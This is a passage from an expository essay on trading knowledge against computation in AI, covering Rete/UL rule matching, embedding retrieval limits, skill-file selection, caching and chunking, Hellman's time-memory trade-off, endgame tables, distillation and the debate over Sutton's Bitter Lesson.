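| SCA-Random (learning concepts) | 119,902 | 56.6 | 2,254.3 | 55.0 | 113.0 |

With Rete, learning slowed down all seven programs, by factors of 1.4 to 49. Learning sped up the first four programs, which learn to save time, by factors of 1.3 to 4.3 when they used Rete/UL instead. The other three learn to classify more accurately, so a small slowdown matters less, though learning still made Radar take almost five times as long.

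This is unusually direct evidence for the 1979 claim about organisation. Rete/UL keeps a program's rules and their conditions the same and changes only the data structure that holds them. With the full set of learned rules, this made the programs between 5.7 and 40 times as fast. Achieving the larger speedup through hardware alone would require doubling the machine's speed more than five times.

Rete's poor performance on these programs surprised researchers who had studied smaller ones. In hand-written systems with between about 100 and 1,000 rules, a change to one fact usually affected only 20 to 30 rules, however many there were in total. Doorenbos measured averages of about 10,000 affected rules once his programs had 100,000. He attributed the difference to the way people break a large problem into small subproblems, write a few rules for each, and add a condition that restricts those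 rules to their subproblem. The learned rules were not grouped this way. In SCA-Fixed, for example, every rule tests for the same general context, so a change to a fact about that context affects all of them.

Rete/UL makes up for this by skipping checks that cannot produce a match. At each junction in a Rete network, the matcher compares combinations that satisfy a rule's earlier conditions with facts that satisfy the next one. If one side is empty, a new arrival on the other cannot produce a match, but ordinary Rete still visits the junction to check. With 100,000 rules, it makes a huge number of these useless visits. Rete/UL disconnects the junction from one side while the other is empty, and reconnects it when something arrives there. It must never disconnect both sides at once, because then no arrival could trigger a reconnection.

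Doorenbos ran SCA-Fixed until it had learned more than a million rules and found no significant increase in matching time. SCA-Random, which uses the same method but picks different features to examine in each example, slowed down because its rules have less in common, so the network can share fewer tests.

The experiments have some limits. All seven programs ran on Soar, and Assembler's test boards came from its training set because its learning helps only with boards it has seen before. The random problems also repeat less often than everyday work does. Doorenbos thought this made the test harder for the matcher, since a program given the same problems repeatedly would learn fewer rules.

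He also considered using more computing power. With one processor per rule, a system could test every rule at once, so adding rules would not slow matching until the processors ran out. Each of these programs would need 100,000 processors, most of them checking rules that do not apply.

No known index guarantees a fast match, even in a very simple system where each fact is a single symbol and each rule is a set of symbols that must all be present. With 30 symbols in working memory, the matcher could check the rules one by one, which takes longer as rules accumulate. It could also look up every possible combination of the 30 symbols in a table. The lookup time would not depend on the number of rules, but there are about a billion combinations. If no rule had more than three conditions, 4,525 lookups would be enough. Doorenbos conjectured that, even in this simple case, no algorithm with a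 reasonable amount of memory can always keep the time from growing with either the number of rules or the number of combinations. His results show that the worst case may be rare in practice.

### Retrieval by similarity

Many current systems store knowledge as ordinary text, which has no IF part for a matcher to test. They often find the relevant text using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that a neural network produces from a piece of text. The network is trained to give texts with related meanings similar vectors.

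The system divides its documents into passages, computes a vector for each and stores the results. When a question comes in, the system computes a vector for it and scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. If the question has the vector (0.8, 0.3), a passage with (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.35. The system gives the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten of them, to a language model along with the question.

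Real vectors are much longer. If each has 1,024 numbers, scoring a million passages takes about a billion multiplications, and the work grows in proportion to the number of passages, as it does with naive rule matching. To save time, a system can group similar vectors in advance and score only those in the groups nearest to the question, but it may then miss a good passage in another group.

Similarity is also a weaker test than an applicability condition. If no rule matches, a production system retrieves nothing, whereas a system that always takes the top ten passages retrieves ten even if none is relevant. Similarity can miss exceptions too. "Ignore this road if the railway line lies in between" and "ignore this road unless the railway line lies in between" may get similar vectors because they are about the same things, though they give opposite advice.

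Representing each passage by a single vector also has a mathematical limit. If every vector has only two numbers, each passage is a point on a plane. A question's vector gives a direction, and the passages furthest in that direction score highest. If passages A and B score highest, a straight line separates them from all the others, so the segment joining A and B cannot cross the segment joining any other two passages. Now suppose there are five passages and, for every pair, some question that returns exactly that pair. One could then draw all ten segments between the five points without any crossings, which is impossible by a well-known theorem about graphs. So there is at least one pair that no question returns, however good the network that produced the vectors.

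Weller and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of the embedding vectors limits which sets of documents can rank highest in a search.

For small sets, though, the exact limit is surprisingly loose. Four numbers are enough to return any pair from any number of passages. Number the passages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give passage *t* the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For any two passages *a* and *b*, some question vector gives passage *t* the score

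−(t − a)²(t − b)²,

apart from a constant that is the same for all passages. Passages *a* and *b* score zero and every other passage scores less. The same construction shows that vectors of 1,024 numbers can in principle return any set of up to 512 passages. A generalisation of the five-point argument shows that they cannot return every set of 513 once there are 1,027 passages.

The construction is useless in practice because it needs extreme precision. With 1,000 passages, the vectors contain numbers as large as a trillion, but the scores of a wanted passage and an unwanted one may differ by only 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so it would lose the difference. The vectors also don't reflect what the passages mean, so a network would have little chance of learning to produce them from text. In a real system, precision and training are likely to cause failures long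 before the exact limit does, at least for short lists of results.

### Choosing among skill files

Language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks using software tools, can also keep know-how in *skill files*. Each file contains a name, a short description of when to use it, and written instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form. At the start of a task, the agent's software shows the model only the names and descriptions. The software loads the full instructions only after the model picks a skill that seems to fit.

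The description serves as the IF part of a rule, and reading it is the match cost. Suppose an agent has 200 skills, each with a description of 60 tokens (words or parts of words) and instructions of 3,000. Loading all the instructions would take 600,000 tokens. Loading all the descriptions takes 12,000, plus 3,000 for the instructions of the skill the model chooses. If a skill is useful on one task in a hundred, then for each use the model reads 6,000 tokens of description, over a hundred tasks, and 3,000 tokens of instructions. By Minton's formula, each use must save more than 9,000 tokens' worth of work.

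The model judges which description fits best, rather than testing each one exactly as a production system would, so it can choose wrongly. If each unsuitable skill has one chance in a thousand of looking better than the right one, independently of the others, the model chooses correctly about 91 per cent of the time with 100 skills, but only 37 per cent with 1,000. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since two skills for editing spreadsheets are much easier to confuse than a spreadsheet skill and one for booking flights. Adding a few near-duplicates to a library may therefore cause more errors than adding hundreds of unrelated skills.

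Grouping the skills can help, as it does in hand-written rule systems. If the 1,000 skills come in ten groups of 100, the model can first choose a group and then a skill within it, rejecting nine wrong groups and 99 wrong skills instead of 999 wrong skills. With the same error rate at both stages, it would choose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. It would also read only 110 descriptions instead of 1,000. But the gain depends on whether the groups are as easy to tell apart as the skills, and if the model chooses the wrong group, it can't find the right skill unless it goes back.

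## Storing results instead of computing them again

A system that has found the right knowledge often still has to work out an answer from it, and it may need the same answer again later. Caching stores the answer so that the system doesn't have to compute it again. Hardware designers already used caching, and Lenat and colleagues applied it to the results of a program's own reasoning.

Their example comes from EURISKO, a program that could define new kinds of attribute for the concepts in its memory. Suppose one of its rules needs all the generalisations of the concept "primes":

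1. EURISKO looks under "primes" for a stored list of generalisations and finds nothing.
2. It looks for a definition of "generalisations", which would tell it how to work out the list. That is missing too.
3. It looks for the definition of "definition", which it does have. This is a procedure for building a definition from simpler parts. Here the parts are "immediate generalisation" and an instruction to apply it repeatedly.
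4. EURISKO applies the finished definition to "primes" and gets "numbers", then "objects", then "anything", where the chain ends.

The program then stores the list under "primes" and records that it computed the value in cycle 9, taking 54 milliseconds and using six list cells (small units of memory). A cycle is the time the program spends on one task.

EURISKO also stores the definition it built in step 3. If a rule later needs the generalisations of "duck", the program can go straight to step 4. The definition helps with every concept, unlike the list, which is useful only for requests about primes.

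### When to trust a stored value

A stored value may be out of date, so EURISKO lets the part of the program that requests it set limits on recomputing. In the note's example, EURISKO uses the stored list if it is less than three cycles old, or if recomputing it would probably take more than 200 milliseconds or more than 40 list cells. Otherwise it computes a new one.

If the recorded time and space are a good guide, computing a new list would take 54 milliseconds and six cells, well within both limits, so EURISKO accepts the old list only while it is fresh. It would reuse the list in cycles 10 and 11 and recompute it in cycle 12. With a limit of 50 milliseconds instead of 200, it would accept the list at any age.

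A break-even rule makes the trade-off more precise. Let computing the value cost C, storing it S and looking it up L. Suppose there will be *n* more requests, and each time there is a probability *p* that the value has gone stale. If the program can tell when this has happened, it computes and stores the value again. The *n* requests then cost S + n(L + p(C + S)) with caching and nC without it, so caching pays when

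S/n + L + pS < (1 − p)C.

This example uses EURISKO's 54 milliseconds for C and assumes that storing takes 2 milliseconds and a lookup takes 1. With ten requests and a 10 per cent chance of staleness, caching reduces the total time from 540 milliseconds to 68. If the computation took only 2 milliseconds, caching would reduce the total from 20 milliseconds to 16 at the same chance of staleness, but raise it to 32 at a 50 per cent chance.

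A program often can't determine whether a stored value is stale. It should reuse the value only while pE < C, where p is the chance that the value is stale, E is the harm from using a stale value, and C is the effort of recomputing it, measured in the same units. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as recomputing, that chance must be below 5 per cent. A value with a 1 per cent chance of changing in each cycle reaches that level after about five cycles.

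### From discovery down to lookup

Lenat and colleagues described a hierarchy of saved results that runs from open-ended discovery through deduction and calculation down to lookup, with caching at the bottom. Experience at one level can produce a substitute that does nearly the same job one level lower.

They mention a chess puzzle in which a short algorithm had recently replaced a search. The puzzle is to place *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* board so that none attacks another. Someone who solves a few boards by trial may notice a heuristic, that queens a knight's move apart often fit together. On a 12-by-12 board, there are 479,001,600 ways to put one queen in each row and column, but the heuristic quickly leads to one that works: columns 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 in the first six rows, then columns 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in the rest.

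The same pattern fails on an ordinary 8-by-8 board, where the queens in the second and fifth rows attack each other. One can show with some algebra that, among even-sized boards, it fails only when *n* leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 6. Adding separate rules for those boards and for odd-sized ones gives an algorithm. A program that often needs the 12-by-12 solution can store its twelve column numbers instead of running the algorithm, but those numbers don't help with a board of any other size.

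### Do people store redundant links?

Lenat and colleagues believed that human memory works similarly. In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian had proposed that people save memory by storing categories in a hierarchy and inferring other links between them. People confirmed "a canary is a bird" faster than "a canary is an animal", as if each step up the hierarchy took time. But in 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people confirm "a dog is an animal" faster than "a dog is a mammal", even though "mammal" is the nearer category. Lenat and colleagues took this as evidence that people store frequently used links directly, even when they could infer them.

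The evidence against inference up a hierarchy has held up better than the evidence for stored links. *Semantic Memory Redux* (Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, 2012) says that familiarity and associations between words confounded earlier experiments, producing contradictory results. The researchers therefore taught people new material, such as nested categories of artificial bugs. Response times fit inference up a hierarchy in only one of their four experiments, in which people memorised the hierarchy as pairs of unfamiliar names. The researchers concluded that people can make such inferences but avoid them when possible.

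Caching would explain this, but so would other theories. Rips and his colleagues attributed their own result to how similar people find the two concepts, which requires no stored link between them. Response times also measure more than retrieval, because they depend on the other statements in the test. In *The Representation of Coordinate Relations in Lexical Semantic Memory*, people took longer to confirm true statements when the false ones reversed a category and its member than when they paired unrelated words.

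Studies of practice give more direct evidence of caching. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp (1991) asked people to check equations such as A + 2 = C. At first, people took longer when the number was larger, as they would if they were counting through the alphabet. After long practice, the size of the number made little difference, but it mattered again when they switched to letters they had not practised. They had apparently memorised particular answers, since faster counting would have helped with the new letters too.

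People may also store larger structures this way. Barbara Hayes-Roth's *The Evolution of Cognitive Structures and Processes* (1976) proposed that, with enough learning, a whole knowledge structure can become a single unit in memory that a person activates all at once. Three experiments confirmed several of the theory's more unusual predictions.

### Chunking in Soar

Soar's chunking stores a solution together with the conditions for reusing it. In the baseball example from Lehman and colleagues, Soar chooses between two pitches and stores the result as a new rule. The rule's conditions leave out the memories and intermediate steps that Soar used to make the choice. The next time those conditions hold, Soar can use the rule to choose before a tie arises.

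This makes a chunk more widely useful than an ordinary cached value. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe the situation. A cache that requires all 20 to match can reuse its answer in only one of 1,048,576 possible situations. The pitcher's rule tests four facts (the wind, the left-handed batter and the two proposed pitches), so it applies in 65,536. It may be wrong in many of them, because its preference for a curve ball comes from one home run in one windy game. The rule doesn't record how weak that evidence was.

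In *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (1987), John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom measured how much learning reduced the number of decisions Soar needed for part of the computer-configuration task that R1 performed. A version of Soar with little knowledge about which steps to try first needed 1,731 decisions without learning. With learning on, it needed 485, because it could use rules learned early in the run later in that run. When it repeated the task, it needed seven decisions.

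Another version, with more hand-written rules to guide the search, needed 150 decisions without learning. After learning, it also needed seven. So for an exact repeat of one task, the program's own saved searches could fully replace the extra hand-written rules. The comparison does not show how well either would work on a new task.

### Storing part of the work

A program can also store a few points along a computation and recompute the stretches between them. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) used this idea to break ciphers. Suppose an attacker has the encrypted version of a known text and wants to find the key. The attacker could try all N possible keys each time there is a new key to find, or encrypt the text with every key in advance and store the N results.

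In Hellman's method, the attacker picks a random key, encrypts the text with it, shortens the result to the length of a key, and uses that as the next key. After *t* steps, the attacker stores the first and last keys of this chain and discards the rest. A table of *m* chains represents up to *mt* keys with *m* stored pairs.

To find a secret key, the attacker shortens the encrypted text in the same way and continues the chain until it reaches a stored endpoint. The attacker then recomputes that stored chain from the beginning to check whether it contains the secret key. Most matches are false alarms, in which the attacker's chain has joined the stored one at a later key, and the attacker must keep searching. Hellman showed that checking false alarms adds at most about 50 per cent to the expected work.

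Two chains that reach the same key are identical from then on, so adding more or longer chains to one table eventually brings little benefit. Hellman therefore stopped at about mt² = N. Such a table covers roughly one key in *t*, and the attacker needs about *t* tables, each with a different way of shortening the result. Ignoring constant factors, the memory M and the number of steps T are

M = mt and T = t², so M²T = N².

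Hellman tested the method on a version of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then a widely used cipher, reduced to 1,024 keys. Twenty tables of ten chains, each ten steps long, covered 81.3 per cent of the keys. The full cipher has about 7 × 10¹⁶ keys, which he rounded up to 10¹⁷. With 10⁶ tables of m = 10⁵ chains, each t = 10⁶ steps long, the tables hold 10¹¹ pairs and a search takes 10¹² steps. That is a millionth of the memory of a complete table and a hundred-thousandth of the steps of an exhaustive search.

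Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $4 million could find 100 keys a day for around $10 each, compared with $5,000 each by exhaustive search. But building the tables would first take about a year and as many operations as trying every key once. The machine costs as much as 800 exhaustive searches, so it makes sense only for an attacker with a steady supply of keys to find.

The method doesn't need any pattern in the cipher. Hellman's analysis treats each encryption step as a random function, which has no structure for a heuristic to exploit. The saving comes entirely from reusing the results of one large computation for many later problems.

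### Storing every answer

Chess endgame tables store the result, with best play, of every position that has few enough pieces. A program builds them backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmated position as lost for the player to move. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the current position is won. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the current position is lost. The program repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

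In a chess endgame, looking up a stored result replaces a search that could be hundreds of moves deep, but the number of results to store grows quickly with each added piece. There are about 3.8 trillion legal positions with six pieces, counting the kings, and about 424 trillion with seven. Ronald de Man's heavily compressed Syzygy tables take up roughly 150 gigabytes for six pieces and 17 terabytes for seven. At the same rate of compression, the 38,000 trillion positions with eight pieces, a quarter of the 32 that begin a game, would need about 1,500 terabytes.

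### Search that trains its own guide

A neural network can store approximate results in a fixed amount of memory, without a separate entry for each position, and it gives an estimate even for positions it has never processed. In *expert iteration*, a search produces good answers, a network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber (2017) used this method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* to train a program for the board game Hex. Starting from random play, the program learned to beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

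AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, used a similar loop for chess, shogi and Go. For each position, its network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses the probabilities to select which moves to examine and the estimates to evaluate the positions they lead to. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move.

Suppose the network gives a certain move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 560 of the 800 simulations on it. The share of simulations, 70 per cent, becomes the training target π for that move. At the end of the game, the actual result *z* becomes the target for *v*. Training adjusts the network to reduce

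(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum covers all the legal moves, plus a small penalty for large parameters. Next time, the network would give the move a higher probability from the start. The search could then spend its 800 simulations looking further ahead, and its results would again become targets. The loop can continue to improve the program as long as searching with the network gives better moves than the network gives by itself.

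Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested how much of a search a network could store. They took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess program Stockfish evaluate about 15 billion moves for 50 milliseconds each, which amounts to about 24 years of computing on one processor. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The network played by choosing the legal move with the highest predicted score, without looking further ahead.

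The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, a grandmaster's level, but only 2299 against other programs. The two ratings are not directly comparable because they come from different groups of opponents, though programs also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. The network had difficulty finishing some games it was clearly winning, so the researchers let Stockfish help finish them. It also received only the current position, not the earlier ones, so it could not recognise a draw by repetition without an additional check.

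In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers changed how a chess network represents the relations between squares. They reported that it matched the earlier networks' playing strength and puzzle-solving with 30 times less computation.

### Preparing and distilling language models

Language models can also do some of their work before a question arrives. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into a context containing the facts and a question. A model first read the context and wrote down conclusions likely to be useful. On two sets of problems, it then needed about a fifth as much test-time compute to reach the same accuracy. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

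The cost figure depends on Lin and colleagues' assumption that a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated in advance. Suppose preparation takes 5,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. Under their assumption, preparation costs as much as 500 answer tokens and saves 800 per question, so it lowers the total cost from the first question. If all tokens cost the same, it lowers the total cost only from the seventh. They also found that preparation helped more when the question was easier to predict from the context.

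Distillation makes such savings permanent by storing results in a model's parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written out by its large model R1. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) solved only 47.0 per cent.

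Distillation can also take much less computation than reinforcement learning. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team tried both on an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0 per cent on the same competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 processor-hours. Distillation, in which the model wrote its own solutions and learned from a larger model's probabilities for each token, raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 processor-hours. The 1,800 hours do not include training the larger model, so the saving depends on already having one.

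These distilled models still write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In terms of the 1979 ladder, they have mostly stored heuristics for reaching an answer and still do much of the search. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues tried to remove the written reasoning as well. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the accuracy of direct answers rose from 30.0 to 98.0 per cent. The approach failed on mathematical word problems.

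Removing the steps gradually can work better. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a small model to multiply with written steps and then deleted the steps a few at a time. The model eventually multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training on direct answers failed for numbers with more than four digits.

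### Where stored results fail

A rule change can make a whole store of correct results unreliable. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Some older endgame tables ignored this limit, so they list wins that a player cannot force in a real game. The international chess federation extended the limit for certain endings in the 1980s and withdrew the extensions in 1992. A programmer can adapt a search program to such a change by altering one number, but may have to recompute an entire table.

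Networks handle rare cases poorly because training contains few examples of them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to exploit KataGo, a Go program that learned through a loop like AlphaZero's. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring it into surrounding a group of stones in an unusual way and then capturing the stones it had used to surround them. KataGo searched ahead in these games, but its network misjudged the positions the search reached.

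Adding storage also brings smaller and smaller gains when a few requests are common and most are rare. Suppose there are a million possible requests, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A cache with answers to the 1,000 most common requests can handle 52 per cent of all requests, one with 10,000 answers can handle 68 per cent, and one with 100,000 can handle 84 per cent. Each tenfold increase in storage adds the same 16 percentage points, so storing the last 900,000 answers adds no more than storing the 9,000 that raised the figure from 52 to 68 per cent.

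## What raw computation achieves without expert knowledge

Caching, chunking and distillation turn computation into knowledge, but in many of the systems described so far, people also supplied knowledge of their own. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that they should supply much less of it:

- Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than when they began a project.
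- Search and learning can make use of any amount of computation.
- Building in human knowledge improves a system in the short term, but the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way.
- In the long run, therefore, general methods based on search and learning do better, by a large margin.

Falling prices alone do not support this conclusion, because a program full of expert rules also runs faster on a new machine. The argument also depends on the claim that built-in knowledge hinders progress. Sutton argues that researchers who spend time on one approach have less time for the other, and that they become attached to the approach they chose. He also thinks that human knowledge tends to complicate a method, making it less able to use additional computation.

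Built-in knowledge can also hold a program back by excluding correct answers. Suppose two programs run the earlier search, with 30 options at each of eight steps, and each has an hour per problem on a machine that checks a million paths a second. One program uses the five-option rule that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step, so it quickly solves 66 per cent of the problems. The other has no rule and solves about one problem in 180. Sutton assumes in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, after about 11 years the program without a rule could search every path within the hour and solve every problem. The program with the rule would still solve 66 per cent, unless its designers allowed more options at each step.

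Early chess programs examined only a few plausible moves in each position, often missed good ones and played poorly, according to *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997).

### Four chosen cases

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive, deep search on special hardware |
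| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game, to reduce search | Search on a large scale, with evaluations learned from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Hidden Markov models, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and SIFT features | Deep neural networks |

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of unobserved states and uses recordings to estimate how likely each state is to follow another or to produce a given sound. SIFT features are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches.

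Sutton picked these fields as prominent examples of his lesson, so they can show that general methods sometimes win but not how often. Even four fields drawn at random would be weak evidence, because if general methods won in only half of all fields, all four would favour them one time in 16. These four are also not independent, since deep learning contributed to the later successes in Go, speech and vision. The winning systems usually had better algorithms and more data as well as more computation, and some still contained expert knowledge. Marsland and Björnsson report that the best chess programs of 1997 used opening moves prepared by chess masters.

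The claim also has no time limit, so if a hand-built system is still ahead after 20 years, a supporter can reply that the long run has not arrived yet. Sutton is more modest about the lesson than many people who cite him. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

A better test would start from a list of research projects drawn up before anyone knew the results. Two studies are partial steps towards such a test. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) examined 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found that the field had followed Sutton's principles closely. But researchers may have followed them because they worked or because they were fashionable. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman et al.,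 2024) compared methods directly on a range of reinforcement learning tasks, and found that general techniques for stabilising a network's training did much better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is itself a general method in Sutton's sense, so the comparison does not test the value of expert knowledge.

### Two ways to spend computation

Sutton groups search with learning because both can use huge amounts of computation. Search applies it to the current problem, which doesn't help with the next one unless the program stores something. Learning uses it to acquire knowledge that can help with many problems.

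The difference between search and learning matters for the dispute with Lenat. A program that wins by search uses computation in place of knowledge, while one that wins by learning uses it in place of the people who would have entered the knowledge by hand, as Lenat's staff did in his later project Cyc. Sutton notes that learning played little part in the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, whereas modern speech recognition depends on it. A trained speech recogniser holds a great deal of knowledge about words and sounds that nobody wrote down for it.

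Researchers once called general methods "weak" because they did not use human knowledge of the subject. Sutton told Patel that the weak methods "have just totally won". In speech and vision, at least, they succeeded as a way to acquire knowledge, so their success is compatible with Lenat's view that a system needs a lot of knowledge.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The simplest way to spend more computation on one problem is to keep trying until an answer passes a check. With a language model, this means generating many answers to the same question, which researchers call *repeated sampling*. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

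1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 63 per cent. Knowledge that raises the chance per try to 10 per cent gives a 65 per cent chance of success within ten tries. To reach 95 per cent, the solver needs 299 tries without the knowledge and 29 with it. The knowledge therefore cuts the computation needed by a factor of about ten, equivalent to 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

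As with the rules that narrow a search, the gain multiplies when the knowledge helps at every step. A solver that must get ten steps right, with a 50 per cent chance at each, succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries. Raising that chance to 80 per cent raises *p* to 10.7 per cent, which helps as much as making 110 times as many tries.

If a checker could confirm each step separately, the solver would need two tries per step on average, or 20 tries for ten steps instead of 1,024. Proof checkers help only partly, because they confirm that a step is valid, and a valid step may not lead to a solution.

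The formula is also too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. If a solver has a 2 per cent chance per try on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 1 per cent. But 100 tries solve only 43 per cent of the problems instead of the 63 per cent the formula predicts. No number of tries can solve more than half, because the rest require some knowledge the solver doesn't have.

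### Without a reliable checker

If nothing can check the answers, generating a correct one is not enough, because the system still has to pick it out. With one correct answer among 100, a random pick does no better than a single try. Choosing the most common answer can be even worse. If the correct answer comes up in 1 per cent of tries and one particular mistake in 5 per cent, more tries make the system more likely to choose the mistake.

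An imperfect checker limits what more tries can achieve. Suppose the checker passes every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, and the system accepts the first answer that passes. If 1 per cent of tries are correct, 10,000 tries produce 100 correct answers that pass and 99 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is correct only about half the time, however long the system keeps trying. If expert knowledge raises the share of correct tries to 10 per cent, 1,000 correct answers and 90 wrong ones pass, and an accepted answer is correct 92 per cent of the time. A system without that knowledge could make up for it with ten times as many tries if its checker were perfect, but no number of tries is enough with this checker.

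Formal mathematics has unusually good proof checkers. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

Where answers can't be checked automatically, people often have to judge them. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits what a system can learn, because it cannot discover a better strategy that its human judges don't appreciate. They would rather reward a system for measurable effects, such as a student's exam results or a patient's resting heart rate.

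Such measurements take time, however, and a faster computer does not speed them up. If a laboratory needs a day to test a new material, it can test 365 a year. If each test has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the laboratory has less than a 4 per cent chance of succeeding that year. Better knowledge of chemistry could raise that chance when cheaper computation alone could not. A simulation would allow many more tests, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulation of it.

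### The human work that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks soon replied to Sutton's essay with *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that systems relying on massive computation still depend on human ingenuity, and that Sutton had overlooked where that ingenuity is applied.

One example is the convolutional network, then the standard method for labelling images. Its designers build in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture by applying the same small detector at every position. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a five-by-five detector has 25 adjustable numbers and fits in 9,216 positions. A network with a separate detector for each position would have to learn 230,400 numbers, and pictures of cats in one corner would not help it recognise a cat in another. Brooks thought that making a network learn this assumption instead would increase the computation needed for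 training by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Engineers could try to correct the network by training it on a huge set of labelled images, but he considered that as much a way of building in knowledge as programming the network to handle colour. People also choose the network's design and plan its training. He wanted comparisons to include all this work, along with the electricity and large budgets that training requires.

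Brooks is right that the human work should be counted, but some human contributions restrict a system much more than others. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few similar assumptions. These help with almost any object, whereas knowing that stop signs are red helps with only one. A comment under Brooks's essay suggests a useful test: built-in knowledge should exclude incorrect solutions but not correct ones. Convolution mostly passes this test, but the early chess programs' selection of plausible moves failed it.

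Sutton later came close to Brooks's position on one point. He told Patel that when today's networks generalise well to new situations, it is because researchers kept modifying them until they did. In his view, nothing in *gradient descent*, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, makes a network generalise well.

### The dispute over language models

Language models hold enormous amounts of human knowledge, which they acquire through a general method that uses a lot of computation. Sutton acknowledged both facts in the interview with Patel. By 2026 he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They improved greatly by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

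His deeper objection is that language models have no standard of truth to learn from. A model trained to predict text learns what a person would say next, whereas a system that predicts what will happen in the world can compare its prediction with the result and correct itself. In ordinary use, a language model's parameters stay the same whatever happens after it answers.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that Sutton's original warning covered the knowledge researchers build into a system but not the knowledge in its training data. A Go program can generate as many games as its designers have the computing power for, but text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Text generated by another model still depends on people, because that model learned from them too. Rogers also compares selecting training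 data to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of the pattern itself.

Her argument is strongest for subjects such as customs and current events, where a system cannot compute the facts and has to get them from people or records. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a checker can provide new information about which answers are right.

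Patel defended language models as a starting point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and he argued that they could not have done so from scratch because they first needed human data to get some answers right. His argument is supported by the fact that reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce. Training has them if a model that imitates people solves a problem once in 100 tries, but may never find one if it starts from random text that contains a solution once in 10³⁰ tries.

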